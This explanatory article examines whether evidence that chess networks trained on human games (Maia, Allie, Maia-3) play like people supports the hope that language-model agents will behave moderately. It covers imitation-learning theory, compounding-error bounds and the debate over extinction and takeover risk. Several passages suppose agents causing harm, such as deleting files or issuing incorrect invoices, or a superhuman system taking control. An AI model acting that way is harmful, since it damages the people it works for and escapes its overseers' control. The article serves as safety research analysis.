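# Whether findings from chess imitation transfer to language models that imitate people

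## What is imitation training, and what is inferred from chess?

In imitation learning, a machine learning program learns a task from records of how others performed it, instead of by trial and error. Chess is convenient for studying this because hundreds of millions of online games have been recorded. Several research groups have trained neural networks on these games to predict the moves people make, rather than the moves that win. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training in a similar way, by learning to predict text that people wrote. Some people therefore think the chess networks give reason for optimism about AI. They reason that if a network trained to copy people plays like a person, an AI system first trained on human writing may also act like a person, with ordinary human restraint.

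### Learning from recorded actions

An imitation learner acquires a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "teachers" for the people or programs that supply the recorded behavior, who are also commonly called demonstrators. Gavenski and colleagues avoid the more usual word "expert" because teachers need not be good at the task. The learner gets pairs of situations and actions but no reward for results, even where the task has a natural one, such as winning. An imitation model, in the strict sense, has had only this kind of training.

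The network starts with arbitrary parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. For each recorded situation, it outputs a probability for every possible action, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the demonstrator's action more probable. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each recorded action, averaged over the data.

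If 60 percent of players in some position choose move A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C, a policy with exactly those probabilities has an average error (cross-entropy) of about 0.90. A policy that puts 98 percent on A and 1 percent on each of the others has an error of about 1.85, because its error is large whenever somebody plays B or C. The policy that reproduces the players' frequencies has the lowest error. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that if k demonstrators with policies f₁ to fₖ are equally likely to supply the action in every situation, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy is their plain average, (f₁ + … + fₖ)/k. This holds regardless of the quality of the moves, so the ideal imitator gives B 30 percent even if B is a blunder.

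A policy only supplies probabilities, so the program still has to pick an action. Sampling means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the example's 60, 30 and 10 percent become roughly 78, 20 and 2. At 0.1, move A has 99.9 percent. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, which also leaves only the most probable action as the temperature approaches zero.) The same trained network can therefore vary its moves or play almost deterministically, and a claim about how it behaves is incomplete without the temperature.

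### A chess position and a text prompt

The two kinds of prediction look similar when written out. The text example below adapts a short story from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

| | Chess position | Text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The opening moves 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, with Black to play | A story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants; the text stops just after she asks |
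| What it predicts | Black's next move | The next word or piece of a word, then the one after that |
| Plausible continuations | The pawn move a6, which attacks the bishop; the developing move Nf6; the solid d6 | David agrees warmly, makes an excuse, or writes a lukewarm letter |
| Size of the choice | Thirty legal moves | Tens of thousands of word pieces at each step, and no list of legal stories |
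| What lowers the error | More probability on the move that the player made | More probability on the words that the author wrote |
| What has no effect on it | Whether the move is good | Whether David behaves well |

Accurate prediction requires more than memorizing phrases. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing many different chess games requires understanding the rules, and that continuing David's story requires some model of what David and Linda want and believe. The optimistic argument relies on this knowledge of people, since a system that predicts people has to represent human motives in some form.

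Some chess networks take in a board and output probabilities over moves. Zhang and colleagues used a design closer to a language model. Their networks receive the game as a line of text and predict it one character at a time, from an alphabet of 32 symbols. The networks aren't given the rules of chess and can output illegal moves.

### Ratings, search and training data

Chess players measure strength by rating, a number computed from game results. In the classic Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 76 percent, with a draw counting as half a win. Lichess, the free website that supplies the games for much of the research, uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020)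 gives the average Lichess rating as 1525, with 5 percent of players below 1000 and 10 percent above 2000.

A chess rating summarizes a player's results but doesn't show how the player got them. Two players rated 1500 may lose in quite different ways, and a strong program weakened to 1500 may lose in ways no person does. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore distinguish matching people's overall performance from matching their individual decisions. Matching decisions requires a different measure, move-matching accuracy, which is the share of positions in which the model's top move is the one the human played.

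Conventional chess engines also rely on external search, a program outside any neural network that tries out sequences of moves. It considers possible moves, the opponent's replies and the answers to those, scores the resulting positions, and works backward to choose the move with the best prospects. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot change the final choice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that reached superhuman play in chess, uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates which side has the better position. Without search, the network can still play by choosing a move directly from the position.

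What a chess network learns depends on where its training data come from.

- **Human games.** The target is the move a person made. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained Maia, a family of networks for predicting human play, in this way. They replaced the question "What move should be played?" with "What move will a human play?"
- **Self-play games.** AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, learned from games against themselves, without human games. Training moves the network toward the moves that its search preferred and toward better forecasts of who won. Results therefore shape the policy directly.
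- **Engine evaluations.** Researchers run an engine such as Stockfish on many positions and train a network to reproduce its preferred moves or its estimates of the winning chances. A network that copies the preferred moves is an imitation model, but its demonstrator is a search program and no person. A network that learns the estimates and then plays the move with the highest one is choosing by expected result, which is no longer imitation in the strict sense.

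All of these are called "chess networks", so it is easy to attribute a finding about one to another. A finding about Leela is relevant to models of human players only if self-play did not cause it.

### From text predictor to agent

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, articles, code and conversations. The resulting base model is an unusual imitation model because its training text describes many things that nobody did, whereas a chess record lists only what players did. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects future AI to be very dangerous, notes in *Foom & Doom 2* that the training text includes fiction and data dumps, and that a model may generalize from it in ways no human would. He also notes that this training turns observations directly into behavior, so if the letter "a" comes next in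 the data, the model learns to output "a" in that context. A base model therefore doesn't need the desire to imitate that leads people to imitate others.

In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, on ratings of its answers or on rewards, for instance for code that passes its tests. Marks and colleagues think of this stage as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe current leading language models as agents trained by reward, or reinforcement learning, with a penalty that keeps each one close to a purely predictive "base policy". The two descriptions are compatible, but the first draws attention to the risk of picking the wrong character, and the second to the risk of drifting away from the imitative base policy.

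A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running code or using a browser, over many steps. Typically, an ordinary program passes the task to the model as text, runs any command the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. An odd prediction that would produce an odd sentence in a story may delete a file in an agent, and every later prediction then starts from a situation the agent created.

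### The optimistic inference

With these terms in place, the reasoning from chess to agents can take the form of an argument:

1. Chess models trained to predict people's moves behave like people.
2. Language models are also trained to predict what people did, in their case what people wrote.
3. So agents built from language models should behave like people too, and therefore be moderate.

Some writers defend a similar conclusion without relying on chess. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation, easy to tell from a real human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well.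 In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes agrees that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not. He still rejects the hopeful forecast, because he expects superhuman systems to get their abilities from pursuing outcomes rather than from imitation.

Cohen and Hutter reason about an advanced imitator in general. Chess lets researchers check such reasoning by building an imitator and measuring how its play compares with that of its demonstrators.

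The argument still needs two premises. The first is that imitation training, rather than some peculiarity of chess, produces the human-like play. The second is that post-training and the agent's surroundings leave the human-like behavior in place. Cohen and Hutter claim safety only for imitation learners and say that other kinds of AI should worry us, so their argument covers a reward-trained agent only if the second premise holds. Zhang and colleagues likewise set post-training aside and study only what prediction provides.

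"Moderate" here means staying inside the human range, the spread of behavior found among the demonstrators. That range includes fraud and cruelty, so acting like a person doesn't necessarily mean acting like a decent one. A moderate agent could still do harm, though only of a familiar kind.

Three conclusions drawn from chess are open to testing in language models:

- **Moderate behavior:** an imitation model's actions stay inside the human range.
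- **Transcendence:** an imitation model can score higher than every one of its demonstrators.
- **Learned search:** a network can develop look-ahead, that is, computation inside the network that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, without any external search.

The conclusion about moderate behavior is reassuring for safety, but the other two suggest that an imitator may be more capable, or more given to planning, than the word "imitation" implies. People disagree about how much learned search matters. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* treats it as central to whether language models will reach human abilities without new algorithmic ideas. But Erik Jenner, one of the researchers who looked for look-ahead in Leela, calls the results "only mildly useful for AI safety" in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

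### When a finding transfers

A finding transfers to a new setting when the mechanism behind it and the conditions it needs are both present there. Repeating the chess experiment, however carefully or often, would show that the result holds in chess, but not why it holds or whether the same cause exists elsewhere.

Even if a model that imitates chess players uses look-ahead search, a language model that imitates people may not. In the discussion *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Matt MacDermott imagines a system that chooses its chess moves by explicit look-ahead but picks its jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. Even proof that this system searches when it plays chess would give no information about how it picks jokes. If one system can differ this much between two tasks, two separately trained systems, such as a chess model and a language model, certainly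 can.

The mechanism may also be present in another setting without the conditions it needs. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because programs already surpass people at it, because websites record each decision together with its context, and because the players cover a wide and well-measured range of skill. These are excellent reasons to study chess, but other settings may lack any of these features. The chess board contains nearly all the information that bore on the player's choice. An email in a training set seldom reveals what its writer knew, feared or had promised somebody, so the same training method has less information to learn from.

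Cohen and Hutter make a related complaint about some of the pessimists. They write that computer scientists don't usually take seriously a claim about what algorithm A will do when the only evidence is a study of algorithm B. The complaint applies equally to an optimist who studies a chess predictor and draws conclusions about a reward-trained agent with a browser. The optimist's conclusion could still be true, because an agent might turn out moderate for reasons unrelated to chess, but then the evidence would have to come from studying agents.

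## How closely do chess models trained on human games play like people?

The best current model of human chess players predicts about 57 percent of their moves in online games. The first such model, published in 2020, predicted slightly more than half. Engines built to win match human moves less often, and weakening them doesn't make them play like weak humans. The imitation models reproduce many human mistakes, and one also predicts how long people think and when they resign. They still differ from human players in some ways, most clearly against very strong opponents.

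### The first Maia networks

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine Maia networks, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in its band. Its input is the current position and the last six moves by each side. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength in about 12 million self-play games, so a shortage of games doesn't explain why Maia plays like an amateur.

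They tested on another 10,000 games from each band, or roughly 500,000 positions per band. They left out the first five moves by each player, which makes prediction harder because many people know those moves by heart. They also left out moves by players with under 30 seconds left, because people short of time often move almost at random, and this makes prediction easier.

Versions of Stockfish limited to searching 1 to 15 half-moves ahead predicted the human's move 33 to 41 percent of the time. The best version of Leela reached 46 percent. The Maia networks ranged from 46 to nearly 53 percent, with the lowest figure coming from the network trained on games by 1900-rated players when it predicted the moves of 1100-rated players.

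Maia differs from the engines more clearly in the results for each rating band than in the averages. Every version of Stockfish, including the weakest, predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players. Each Maia network did best near the band it was trained on, usually one band higher. The 1100 network, for example, peaked at 50.8 percent on players rated in the 1200s. The 1100 and 1900 networks still choose the same move in 65 percent of positions, a higher rate of agreement than between any Maia network and any engine, so much of what they learned is common to amateur play in general.

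In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) explains how an engine can play at an amateur's level and still seem inhuman. One common way to weaken an engine is to set a handicap, say two pawns, and have it choose a move it scores about that much below the best one. In Klein's example, any human player would move White's bishop to safety. The engine scores the next-best move only 1.5 pawns lower, so a two-pawn handicap lets it leave the bishop to be captured. Klein recalls playing engines weakened this way that gave up a bishop for a pawn without compensation, then played like a grandmaster for the rest of the game.

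### Predicting mistakes

Maia also predicts bad moves. When a player made a terrible mistake, such as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25 percent of the time, according to a blog post by the University of Toronto CSSLab, the group behind Maia. A random guess among 30 legal moves would be right about 3 percent of the time. This result is evidence against the possibility that weak players make good moves with random blunders mixed in. If they did, no model could learn an 1100-rated style, because random blunders are unpredictable.

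McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The network was right 67.7 percent of the time when given only the board, and 71.7 percent when also given the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's evaluation. Human error therefore has a pattern, but much of it remains unpredictable even with this information. Maia also predicts good moves more accurately than bad ones.

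Adding a small Monte Carlo tree search, with ten simulated continuations, lowered the Maia networks' accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. More simulations made no further difference. A plausible reason is that search replaces natural-looking moves with ones that hold up under calculation, while amateurs with a few minutes on the clock often play the natural-looking move.

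### One model for all ratings

Maia's nine networks learned separately, so their predictions could be inconsistent across skill levels. For example, they might predict that players at one level handle a position correctly, that players at the next level blunder, and that players one level higher get it right again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings. The opponent's rating matters because people may play more cautiously against someone stronger. The original Maia had learned only from evenly matched games, so Tang and colleagues added uneven ones and gave them extra weight in training. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) puts Maia-2's training data at 9.15 billion moves.

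Maia-2 matched 53.25 percent of human moves on average across three skill groups, against 51.39 percent for the best single Maia network. Its perplexity was also lower, at 4.07 against 4.67. Perplexity is calculated from the cross-entropy error, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves.

Tang and colleagues also checked how often the probability of the correct move rose steadily as they raised the player's rating. The original Maia networks showed this pattern in 1 percent of a random sample of positions, and the newer Maia-2 showed it in 27 percent. Some of the exceptions may reflect how people actually improve, since players can pick up a bad habit before they learn a better one.

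### Thinking time and resignation

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) built Allie, a model that predicts a player's moves, how many seconds the player will think, and whether the player will resign. They trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes in total.

Allie resembles a language model more closely than Maia does. It processes the game as a sequence of moves, and its chess training started from the parameters of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Allie is also trained to predict who will win, but this doesn't reward it for choosing winning moves, so without external search it remains an imitation model.

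Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with players' actual times, so they account for about half of the variation. Allie tends to predict shorter times than people take. Most blitz moves take under five seconds, so a low guess is usually close.

Allie resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in only 0.1 percent of those where the player had continued. Even at that low rate, it could resign too early in up to about 4 percent of games if it makes 40 moves in each.

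Siu and Istead later tested Allie on Lichess games and face-to-face tournament games. It matched players' moves at similar rates, 53.9 percent on Lichess and 55.7 percent in the tournaments, but its score for predicting resignations, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.64 to 0.09. A model can therefore predict a new group of players' moves well and still be wrong about their other habits.

### What Maia-3 improved

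In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced a network design suited to the geometry of the board and used it to train Maia-3. The design is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares affect one another in a given position. A model that treats the board as one long line of squares has trouble capturing, for instance, the connection between a rook's square and distant squares on the same row or column. Maia-3 also takes both players' ratings and the seven preceding positions as input.

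Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, a test set that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had assembled.

| Model | Parameters | External search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
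| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI didn't build for chess, did better than both earlier Maia models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chess games its training text contained, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Maia-3 is only slightly more accurate than Allie overall, but the gain reaches about 5 percentage points for very strong players. For weak and average players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50 percent. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players are simple to model but inconsistent, so a better network can't improve predictions much. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to model.

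This limit depends partly on what information the model receives. Removing the earlier positions from the input to a small version of Maia-3 lowered its accuracy from 55.4 to 54.0 percent, and weaker players accounted for most of the loss. Earlier moves probably reveal something about the person playing, such as a plan or a weakness. Behavior that looks random from a single position may therefore be more predictable to a model with more information about the player.

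The earlier finding that search makes a model less human holds for Maia and the amateurs it imitates, but the table shows that it isn't a general rule. A search that stayed close to Allie's human-like policy raised accuracy very slightly, mainly for players rated 2300 or higher. Those players calculate more, so search may bring a model closer to what they do. But Maia-3 does even better without any search, including on strong players, so search may have been making up for weaknesses in the older networks.

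### How a model can miss 43 percent of moves and still play like a person

In this research, "human-like" means matching what a group of players does, including their mistakes, rather than copying one person. The CSSLab points out that even the same person may choose differently when they see a position twice.

In the earlier example, 60 percent of players choose move A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C. A perfect imitation model that always chooses its top move, A, has a move-matching accuracy of 60 percent, and no model could do better without knowing more about the player. If the model samples its moves instead, it matches a randomly chosen player 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Two randomly chosen players would also agree 46 percent of the time, so a model can miss more than half of the moves and still be indistinguishable from the players.

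Siu and Istead measured how well Allie and Maia matched human moves on 11.3 million positions from the original Maia tests. Allie's top move was the one the human played 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent for Maia. On average, Allie gave the human's move a probability of 44.8 percent and Maia gave it 38.6 percent, which is how often each would match if it sampled its moves from those probabilities.

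It is hard to know how close these figures are to the highest accuracy a model could reach. The vast majority of positions from real games occur only once, so nobody can count how often other players would have chosen each move. Move-matching accuracy treats all misses the same, whether the model chose a move that many similar players would have chosen or one that none of them would have considered.

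The score can therefore be misleading in either direction. A model that always plays the most popular move gets the highest possible accuracy but is less varied than the people it imitates. In the example, it would never play B or C, although 40 percent of players do.

### Results from live games

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Maia and different versions of Allie on Lichess, where the models completed 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Unlike move prediction, live games test how a model continues from positions that its own moves helped to create.

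The researchers calculated a performance rating, the rating that would normally produce a player's results. Maia used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating. It performed at 1251 against opponents rated about 1100 and at 2138 against opponents rated about 2500, although even its strongest network had learned from players rated in the 1900s. Maia thus played better than the people it was imitating, probably in part because always choosing the most popular move filters out individual mistakes. Allie, which samples its moves, performed at 1134 without search against the 1100-rated group, much closer to its opponents' level.

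Against players rated above 2400, Maia scored 12.5 percent and Allie without search scored 11.1 percent, although Allie was instructed to play at its opponent's level. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues report that the models lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. One opponent, rated 2038, wrote that "the dropped piece seemed to come out of nowhere". Other players complained that Allie sometimes took a long time to move when it had only one reasonable option.

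In a survey after the games, 28.9 percent of Allie's opponents strongly agreed that it played like a human, compared with 24.8 percent of Maia's. All of the opponents knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their answers. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues recommend a better test, which would hide whether the opponent was a person or a program.

### How much this shows about moderate behavior

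The results support describing these models' usual play as moderate. Their moves follow the habits of players at particular skill levels, and their strength in live games stays within the human range. Weakened engines match human play less closely.

Whether a mistake counts as moderate depends on which players the model is compared with. A model that is supposed to play like a 2400-rated player but gives away a piece for nothing is outside the range of 2400-rated players. It is still within the range of Lichess players as a whole, since beginners often give away pieces. An imitator can therefore behave like a human in the broad sense without behaving like the people it is supposed to imitate.

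Illegal moves provide a clearer test, because the game records contain none. Allie chooses from 1,968 possible moves and has to learn which are legal in each position. It learned the rules well, giving illegal moves a total probability of only 0.2 percent in positions from human games. But it broke them more often in positions that people rarely create. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested it on games of random legal moves. When the king was in check in these games, the total probability of illegal moves rose to 4.1 percent, and Allie's top move was illegal 3.4 percent of the time.

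Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare behavior. If one in every 200 of a model's moves were a move no human would make, its move-matching accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point. Yet if such moves occurred independently, about 18 percent of 40-turn games would contain at least one. They might be a minor annoyance in a sparring partner, but a safety argument has to cover the worst actions as well as the typical ones.

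The live games could have exposed such moves, but the published results are mainly scores, ratings and players' opinions, and don't show how often a model made a move that no comparable person would make. Siu and Istead also caution that scores on prediction tests may not fully reflect how human a model seems over a whole game.

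## Which features of chess does that success depend on?

Chess models imitate people well partly because human play is unusually easy to imitate in chess. A player has about 30 legal moves, sees the whole board, and starts afresh in the next game. Lichess publishes billions of moves with each player's rating. An AI agent that answers a company's email or maintains its software has few of these advantages. It can also do damage, whereas no legal chess move can harm anything outside the game.

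### A short list of moves

The rules of chess determine exactly which moves are legal in a position, so a program can remove illegal moves from a network's output before playing one. Researchers can also teach a network the rules directly. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 to identify the legal moves in each position and to predict the move the human chose.

A good model can cover nearly every move people play with a short list of candidates. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) examined the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probability in positions from very strong players' games. Those 16 included the player's actual move 99.9 percent of the time for players rated 2500 to 2800, and 99.7 percent of the time for players rated above 3000. When Maia-3's first choice is wrong, the player's move is almost always among the next 15.

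Nobody can list every permissible email the way a program can list every legal chess move. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a language model can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of just ten pieces. Most are gibberish, which training makes very improbable, but no rule removes the harmful ones in advance. Developers can narrow the choice by giving an agent only a few tools, such as a search box and a calendar. This restores some of the advantage of chess, although a calendar invitation can still contain any text.

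### Moves that can't do outside harm

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) describes chess as a closed domain with limited real-world impact. A chess model that plays a legal move can, at worst, lose the game.

For safety, the most important feature of chess is that no move can cause a catastrophe. Maia has never caused one, but neither has AlphaZero, which learned without imitating people. A reckless imitator would have the same record as a careful one, so Maia's record is not evidence of restraint.

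Chess games don't contain examples of restraint for a model to copy, either. A player can't steal the opponent's money with a chess move, so no game shows a player deciding against it. Human writing contains many examples of people who keep promises, ask permission or refuse to take part in cruelty. A language model could therefore learn restraint from its training data, while a chess model can't. If agents built from language models turn out to be moderate, their training text is a more likely reason than anything they have in common with Maia.

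### A fully visible board

Both players can see the whole chess board, so in theory the current position contains all the information a player needs to choose a move. For this reason, Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position. They expected earlier moves to have little influence on people's choices. This was nearly right, since Maia-3 became only slightly less accurate without earlier moves.

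Even a small gap in the information a network receives can cause strange behavior. Ruoss and colleagues trained a strong network on Stockfish's evaluations to play without search. It receives the current board but almost none of the game's history. When it is winning easily, several moves may all get the highest possible score, and because it has no record of its earlier plan, it can switch back and forth between two winning plans. It sometimes drew or lost such games. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's five best moves all had winning chances above 99 percent.

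Records of open-ended work normally have much larger gaps. Suppose a sales representative gives a customer a discount because of something the customer said on the phone. The representative's emails show the discount but not the phone call. A model trained on the emails can learn only that representatives sometimes give discounts, so it may give them about as often as people do, but to the wrong customers.

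### One result at the end

An imitation model doesn't learn from results, but researchers need them to judge it. Ratings, the definition of a blunder and the live-game tests all depend on chess games ending with a score that everyone agrees on. It is much harder to say whether an agent that spent a day reorganizing a company's files did it well.

Each chess game has a single result, which also limits the damage from repeated mistakes. A player who makes ten terrible moves loses one game, the same as a player who makes one. An agent that sends out incorrect invoices can keep adding to the harm for as long as it runs.

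### Billions of recorded decisions

Every move in a Lichess game comes with the exact position in which the player chose it. Gavenski and colleagues note that such records are uncommon in the real world and expensive to make. Much of the text on the web is finished work. A published program, for example, rarely comes with the failed attempts, searches and tests that led to it, which are the steps an agent has to take.

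Even Lichess has little human data at the highest ratings. Carlson found that chess programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 12 to 42 percent of the unfiltered data for ratings of 2800 to 2900. Above 3000, their share was 76 to 98 percent. A researcher who didn't check for these accounts could train a model of elite human players mostly on games played by machines. Web text has the same problem to the extent that language models wrote it.

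After Carlson removed these accounts, only 105 players rated above 3000 remained in his test. Maia-3 matched 61.1 percent of their moves. His own system, which adjusts Maia-3's predictions using Stockfish's evaluations and what it has learned about each player, matched 68.4 percent. Maia-3 therefore missed many moves that were predictable. Carlson attributes this to its ratings losing their meaning at this level and to calculation mattering more to these players.

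Models of individual players need a lot of data too. Carlson reports that earlier researchers adapted Maia to particular people by training it further on their games. This improved move-matching accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but it took at least 5,000 games per player. With about 1,000 games the method didn't work, and the ordinary Maia network was often better. At 40 moves a game, 5,000 games contain 200,000 decisions by one person. Hardly anyone leaves a record of that many comparable decisions in other activities, so this result counts against expecting a faithful copy of a particular person.

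A newer method called Maia4All points the other way. According to Carlson, it can predict an individual's moves after only about 20 games, because it starts from what it has already learned about certain prototype players. A model that has learned a whole population's behavior well may need only a small sample to place a new person within it. Language models also learn from a very large population, so a few pages by one writer could reveal a lot about that writer's style, but they may not reveal how the writer behaves when nobody is watching.

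### A rating for every player

An imitation model learns the average of its demonstrators' policies. A mixture of a beginner's and a master's moves would describe neither player. Tang and colleagues point out that some Lichess players are 2,600 rating points apart. Ratings let a chess model average over similar players instead of over everyone.

Writers don't have ratings as chess players do. A user can ask a language model to answer as an expert would, and the model can use the style of a text as a clue to its author's expertise, but many amateurs write as confidently as experts. Even a chess rating measures only playing strength. To train a safe agent, developers would want labels for honesty and caution, which no website calculates.

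### Games that restart

A chess player who loses badly can start a new game. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that earlier mathematical guarantees for imitation all assumed restarts of this kind. Those guarantees would apply to a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not to one that has only one car. A company can't restart its relationship with a client either.

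Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for situations without restarts. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 70 percent probability to the demonstrator sending an apology and 30 percent to a refund, while another assigns 90 and 10 percent. The imitator then apologizes with 70 percent probability and refunds with 10 percent. The remaining 20 percent of the time, it asks the demonstrator to choose. As it learns more, the models agree more closely and it asks less often.

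Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency whose clients left for good if the restaurant recommendations didn't suit them. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. They also proved a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator, which is close to a guarantee of moderate behavior.

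The guarantee requires that the demonstrator's true policy be among those the imitator considers, and that the demonstrator be available to answer questions. Ordinary prediction training, on chess or on text, doesn't involve asking the demonstrator questions.

### How small errors compound

Without restarts, one mistake can lead to others, which is called compounding error. An imitation model learns from situations that its demonstrators reached. If it does something unusual, it may end up in a situation that none of them reached, where its predictions are less reliable and another mistake is more likely. A standard example is a self-driving car that drifts slightly toward the edge of the road, where its human demonstrators never drove, and then keeps drifting.

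Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance at each step of entering a situation unlike those in its training data. The chance that this has happened at least once after 40 steps, roughly the length of a chess game, is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. After 1,000 steps, the chance is over 99.9 percent.

How much this matters depends on whether the model can recover. If it never does, it will be lost for about 7 of the 40 steps on average, and for about 901 of the 1,000 steps. If it has a 20 percent chance of recovering at each step, it will be lost only about 5 percent of the time, however long the task is.

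The classic result, from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), describes an imitator that cannot recover from its mistakes. If the imitator has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, and can lose up to one point at each of the task's H steps, its total loss is at most about εH², a bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives a bound on the expected loss of an imitator that has a chance ε of error at each step of an H-step task. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the imitator never recovers, it loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Multiplying that loss by its chance and summing over every t gives an expected loss of at most about εH², and never more than H. With a 0.01 percent chance of error, the expected loss is about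 0.5 steps on a 100-step task and about 48 on a 1,000-step task. The loss grows nearly a hundredfold when the task is ten times as long, because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps to lose after it.

Ross and Bagnell also proposed training over several rounds of interaction so that the learner can correct its own mistakes. Where recovery is possible, this reduces the bound to about εH. But it requires demonstrators who can say what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, and a collection of old games or web pages can't provide that.

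### When longer tasks don't mean more error

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the loss from ordinary imitation doesn't grow with the square of the length.

The calculation above kept the error rate per step the same for short and long tasks, but longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from. Suppose a model chooses among a few policies, and only one matches the demonstrator at every step of 1,000 complete demonstrations. That policy will probably depart from the demonstrator in only a few of the next 1,000 demonstrations, whether each has 40 steps or 1,000. Its error rate per step would then be much lower on the longer task.

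For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues show that the imitator's expected loss is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the most that an episode can be worth, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula doesn't include the length of the task, but length can still matter if longer tasks have larger stakes or require a larger set of policies.

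Chess meets most of the conditions for this result, while language-model agents meet fewer of them.

| Condition | Models of human chess players | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training minimizes cross-entropy | Yes | Yes in pre-training, but reward training has a different objective |
| The same parameters choose every action | Yes | Yes |
| The total at stake doesn't grow with length | Yes, since each game has one result | Only for some tasks, such as code that either passes a final test or fails it |
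| The model can represent the demonstrator's policy | Probably not exactly, because part of what influences a player isn't in the record | Even less likely, because writers act on much more that isn't in the text |

Foster and colleagues found that the loss shrinks more slowly with added demonstrations when the demonstrators' choices vary, as people's do. The loss still doesn't depend on the task's length if only the final result is scored. But if every step can be scored separately, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. In the worst case, no learning method avoids this, even one that can question the demonstrator. This second case applies to the agent with the incorrect invoices but not to a chess model, which is scored only on the game's result.

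Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which one neural network imitated another. When they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps, the loss didn't noticeably increase for a simulated walking figure, and it fell for the Atari game Beamrider. In a third task, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the correct order, and the loss grew with length. The researchers think this happened because longer strings require a more complicated policy, which is harder to learn. The bracket task is the most like writing text of the three.

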